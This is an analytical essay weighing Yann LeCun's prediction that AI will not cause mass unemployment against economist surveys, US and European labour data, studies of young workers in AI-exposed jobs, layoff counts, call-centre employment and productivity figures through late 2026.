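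McAfee, a researcher at MIT's business school, wrote *Race Against the Machine* with Brynjolfsson in 2011. They argued that digital technology was advancing faster than many workers could adapt, and that this helped explain why jobs were returning so slowly after the financial crisis. US unemployment was then about 9 per cent, but it fell to 3.5 per cent by 2019. That fall supports LeCun's view that such fears pass. But two of his five economists have publicly voiced a worry that he says only people ignorant of economics have.

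### Whether economists agree

The notes for LeCun's May 2023 podcast quoted him as saying that no economist thinks AI will replace jobs. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is a counterexample. Korinek (2023), in *Anton Korinek’s statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, urged senators that November to plan for several scenarios, including ones in which AI can automate most work within 5 to 20 years. That would be between 2028 and 2043. He was asking them to prepare for a possibility, which is different from forecasting it, but he clearly took it seriously. He had also co-written a paper in 2022 on how a society should phase out work, so LeCun's claim was wrong when he made it, at least if he meant it literally. (By July 2026 Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, which LeCun might hold against him, but he had made these arguments years earlier.)

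In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, how AI would affect the number of jobs. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, three expected a net gain and five expected a net loss, though a net loss can be far smaller than mass unemployment.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave numerical forecasts for the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The last row of this table is only approximate because it is calculated from the two rows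 above it.

| Economists' median forecasts | Early 2025 (actual) | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Share of adults in work | 60% | 55% | 52% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect unemployment of only 6 per cent, well below the 10 to 20 per cent in Amodei's warning. So the typical economist agrees with LeCun about the unemployment rate. But they expect participation to fall a long way, as in the town where people who lost their jobs stopped looking. Participation would drop to about 59 per cent by 2050 even with slow AI progress, largely because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute a further fall of 4 points or so in the rapid scenario, equivalent to about 10 million people, to AI. We can't tell from the forecasts how many of those people would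 still want a job, which is what matters for LeCun's prediction.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. In the rapid scenario, their combined forecasts gave about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050. The US rate has not been close to that low in modern times. The sample has problems too, since only a small fraction of the experts invited took part and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, but they couldn't adjust for the traits that make an economist willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

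### Whether economists are the right people to ask

LeCun told people not to listen to him about jobs, but he kept making predictions about them. That would be fine if he were only repeating what economists think, but he is more certain than they are, and he adds his own judgement that AI is no different in kind from earlier technologies. Whether AI can eventually do nearly everything a person can is a question about AI, which LeCun knows far more about than labour economists do.

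LeCun's argument about vested interests applies to him too. Amodei may gain from making his products sound powerful, but LeCun worked for Meta for 12 years and now chairs an AI start-up. Companies like these benefit if the public and politicians are relaxed about AI. These interests don't make either man wrong.

Karger and colleagues provide some evidence for deferring to economists. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. That makes economics the harder part of the question. Under rapid progress, the AI specialists forecast labour force participation of 54 per cent in 2050, almost the same as the economists' 55.

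But economists still have to decide how likely each scenario is, and those judgements go out of date quickly. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Agents could often finish tasks of that length by late 2026. The economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, which was probably too high for office work, though not necessarily for robots.

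Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, now thinks about ten people with AI could do most of what his staff of 35 did. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, says his remarks about replacing the council's staff drew a mostly negative reaction, including from friends and former colleagues. He doesn't claim to be certain, but he worries that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" will hinder efforts to address what is already happening in parts of the labour market.

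## What the data on jobs and productivity show

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, which is far from mass unemployment. But employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month, and a smaller share of adults had work than when LeCun made his prediction.

### Unemployment, participation and payrolls

The first two columns below give the figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published at the time for the months of LeCun's BBC remark and his interview with Fridman. The last figure for November 2026 follows from the two above it.

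| | June 2023 | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Share of adults in work | 60.3% | 60.3% | 59.3% |

Unemployment has risen by less than half a percentage point, but the share of adults in work has fallen by one point, which is more than 2.5 million people in an adult population of about 275 million. Ageing could explain most of this fall, since it lowers US labour force participation by perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 points a year. A fall among people aged about 25 to 54 would be stronger evidence against LeCun's prediction, but there was little sign of one by the summer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that McCrory wrote in July that employment in this age group was near its highest level in decades.

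Unemployment fell in November even though employers cut jobs, because the labour force was shrinking too. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that it shrank by 178,000 people that month and by 1 million over the year. The breakeven rate is the number of new jobs needed each month to keep unemployment steady. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, cites a Dallas Fed estimate that this rate fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to slightly below zero in late 2025, mostly because of lower immigration. Other estimates put it at 20,000 to 50,000, but by any of these estimates a loss of 6,000 jobs is at most a small shortfall.

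Pay data make it hard to accept some analysts' conclusion that the economy had run out of idle workers. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers short of staff would presumably have offered more. About 1.9 million people had also been out of work for at least 27 weeks. They made up 28 per cent of the unemployed, up from under a fifth in mid-2023, but only about 1 per cent of the labour force.

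Europe looks similar so far. Eurostat put unemployment in the euro area at about 6.5 per cent in mid-2023 and just over 6 per cent at the end of 2025. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) reports that two economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) found that European firms making heavy use of AI were more likely to be hiring. A firm that is already growing can afford both AI and new staff, so this doesn't mean that AI creates jobs.

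### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could hide a collapse in hiring for a small group. The best-known search for such a collapse is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and last revised a year later. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, for the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, whose job titles identify their occupations.

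Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then score each occupation's exposure to AI. Each task in the occupation scores 1 if an LLM alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take extra software, and 0 otherwise. They sort the occupations into five groups by overall score and, for each age band, compare employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study gave 13 and then 16 per cent, using a different calculation that adjusts for changes in each firm's overall employment.) Among experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, employment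 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people lost their jobs. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. Where people use it more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, which fits Brynjolfsson's argument for augmentation. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

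Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly. About 57 per cent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 points in those groups equals about 0.9 per cent of all jobs in the sample, and some of the people who missed out will have found other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no sign of widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

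### Whether AI caused the gap

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the fall began too early for AI to have caused it. They are economists at Google, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Almost half of the fall in the study's two main examples, software development and customer service, had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about seven months by then, and OpenAI did not release a version with privacy guarantees for companies until that August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they were using AI to produce goods or services.

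Some blame interest rates rather than AI for the fall in job advertisements. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Advertisements for junior and senior positions then fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing only beginners, junior advertisements would be expected to fall faster.

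A general hiring freeze can make it look as if only young workers are affected. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and no one is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the 22-to-25 band loses a quarter of its members. Older bands stay the same size because as many people age into them as out of them.

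Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. After adjusting for changes in each firm's overall employment, they found that the fall in employment among the most exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, and they conceded that other factors probably explained at least some of the earlier fall. But they rejected interest rates as the main cause, because the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. In the August version of the study, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 points after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates.

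That adjustment may miss how much software firms depended on low interest rates, because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. The gap's later growth is better evidence against Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which a one-off hiring freeze in 2022 can't easily explain. They are probably right about most of the fall up to mid-2023, but their explanation gets weaker the longer the gap grows.

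The study has more serious problems than its timing. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, might have hurt young graduates. But the adjustment might also remove part of AI's effect, since LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. Their answer about timing depends on those estimates.

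The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but 2 in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. So the fall in office jobs may well be real, but the 19 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to young workers nationwide.

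Other research suggests that AI is one of several reasons young people's job prospects have worsened. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* reports that the share of new graduates who are employed has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) examined five possible reasons for young people's worse prospects and found that the overall decline in job openings mattered most. Changes in demand for AI-related jobs had a smaller but still meaningful effect, especially for new graduates.

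### Unemployment among exposed workers

An occupation can lose jobs without unemployment rising, so other researchers have looked at unemployment directly. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study that scores occupations by what people use Claude for at work, giving automated tasks more weight. It compares the quarter of workers with the highest scores with the 30 per cent whose jobs showed almost no use of Claude. Since late 2022, unemployment had risen by about the same amount in both groups. The study could have detected a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession as bad as that of 2007–09, which would have raised unemployment in the high-scoring group from 3 to 6 per cent. McCrory, one of the researchers, reported in July that newer data gave the same result.

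Anthropic found a possible effect on hiring. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI was 14 per cent lower, on average, than in 2022, with no such drop for older workers. The result is barely statistically significant, but it gives the Canaries study some independent support because it comes from a government survey rather than ADP data.

The unemployment rate misses young people who cannot get hired and give up looking. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for them in survey data from June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Counting people who said they wanted a job but had stopped searching added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate. Neither this wider rate nor the official one had risen significantly compared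 with earlier summers, and the official rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This is among the best evidence for LeCun's prediction, because it covers the people most likely to have trouble finding work and counts those who have given up.

Erika McEntarfer, who ran the BLS until 2025, interpreted the official data similarly at the 2026 SIEPR summit. She said that unemployment was rising in the most exposed occupations, but "much more slowly" than among other workers, and that most of the hiring slowdown of the previous year and a half had been in manual jobs. If AI were the main cause of the weak job market, office workers should have done worse than builders and warehouse staff.

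The mix of jobs is changing, though. In *AI and the US labour market*, an ECB study published in June, Moder and Pommer (2026) sort American occupations by the risk that AI will replace their workers. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 per cent in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and grew by 13 per cent in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. After adjusting for differences between industries, Moder and Pommer put the gap at about 15 percentage points and find no significant effect on wages. The high-risk share of all employment fell from 35 to 33 per cent.

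A shift like this, with total employment still growing, is close to what LeCun predicted. But the study uses a baseline from three years before ChatGPT and doesn't measure which employers adopted AI. Some of the shift is therefore probably due to the pandemic, remote work or older kinds of software, although Moder and Pommer found that the gap grew faster after late 2022.

### Layoffs and call centres

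Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend, so for now the AI boom may be supporting more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI. Few laid-off marketing staff will get those construction jobs, which could disappear when the boom ends.

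Companies' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, has good reason to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than mistakes. This makes LeCun's remark that AI is a good scapegoat plausible. A company that blames AI may also mean that it needs the money for data centres, not that software now does the work. But some firms will keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity, and a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave never announces a layoff. If the Canaries study is right that AI mainly affects hiring, counts of layoffs will miss most of its effect.

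Call centre employment data are stronger evidence than company press releases. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, found that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. LLMs are unusually well suited to call centre work, so a fall of about 5 per cent in nearly three years is consistent with the gradual shift that LeCun described to Fridman.

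### Productivity

If AI were already doing a large share of the country's work, output per hour should be rising quickly. According to the BLS, it grew by 1.9 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, slightly below the average since 1947. Between 2007 and 2019 it grew by about 1.5 per cent a year. The BLS's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 alone was an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

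AI probably accounts for little of this. Only about 12 per cent of large businesses were then using it to produce goods or services, according to the Census figures that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite. If those businesses made up 12 per cent of the economy, they would have had to become about 8 per cent more productive in a year to add one percentage point to national growth. By December 2026 about a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to the same Fortune article, so a gain of 4 per cent among them would be enough. That seems achievable, given the 14 per cent gain in Brynjolfsson's customer-support study. But American firms have hardly been hiring, and output per hour also rises whenever firms sell more without hiring, whatever the reason.

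Anthropic's experience shows what heavier use of AI could look like. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Checking the agents' work had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Few companies resemble Anthropic, which builds the technology and has a strong incentive to use it, so these results are weak evidence about the wider economy.

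Modest gains are to be expected with LeCun's 15-year lag. Brynjolfsson thinks larger gains will come sooner. His lab's dashboard quotes him saying we are "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase". If he is right, workers will have less time to change occupations than LeCun assumes.

### What the figures could miss

Most of this evidence covers a period when AI did only a fraction of the work it could have done. Anthropic found in March 2026 that LLMs could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but that people were using Claude for only 33 per cent of them. The exposure scores in the Canaries study are also out of date, because they reflect what LLMs could do in early 2023, before agents could finish a day's programming. The payroll data end in June 2026.

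The unemployment rate is slow to reflect a fall in hiring. People who already have jobs keep them, and a graduate who can't find a first job may stay at university, take bar work or move back home without looking for work. Graduates who do look have often never had an occupation, so researchers can't count them as unemployed programmers or analysts. Comparisons between workers who are exposed to AI and those who aren't can also miss job losses. If displaced office workers took restaurant jobs and pushed other people out, unemployment could rise in both groups together, and the comparison would show no effect of AI.

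The United States also raised tariffs sharply in 2025 and cut immigration, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back on hiring. These conditions could make AI look more harmful than it is, for example if a firm stopped hiring analysts because borrowing had become expensive and people blamed AI. They could also hide harm, because with a million fewer people in the labour force, the economy can lose jobs without unemployment going up.
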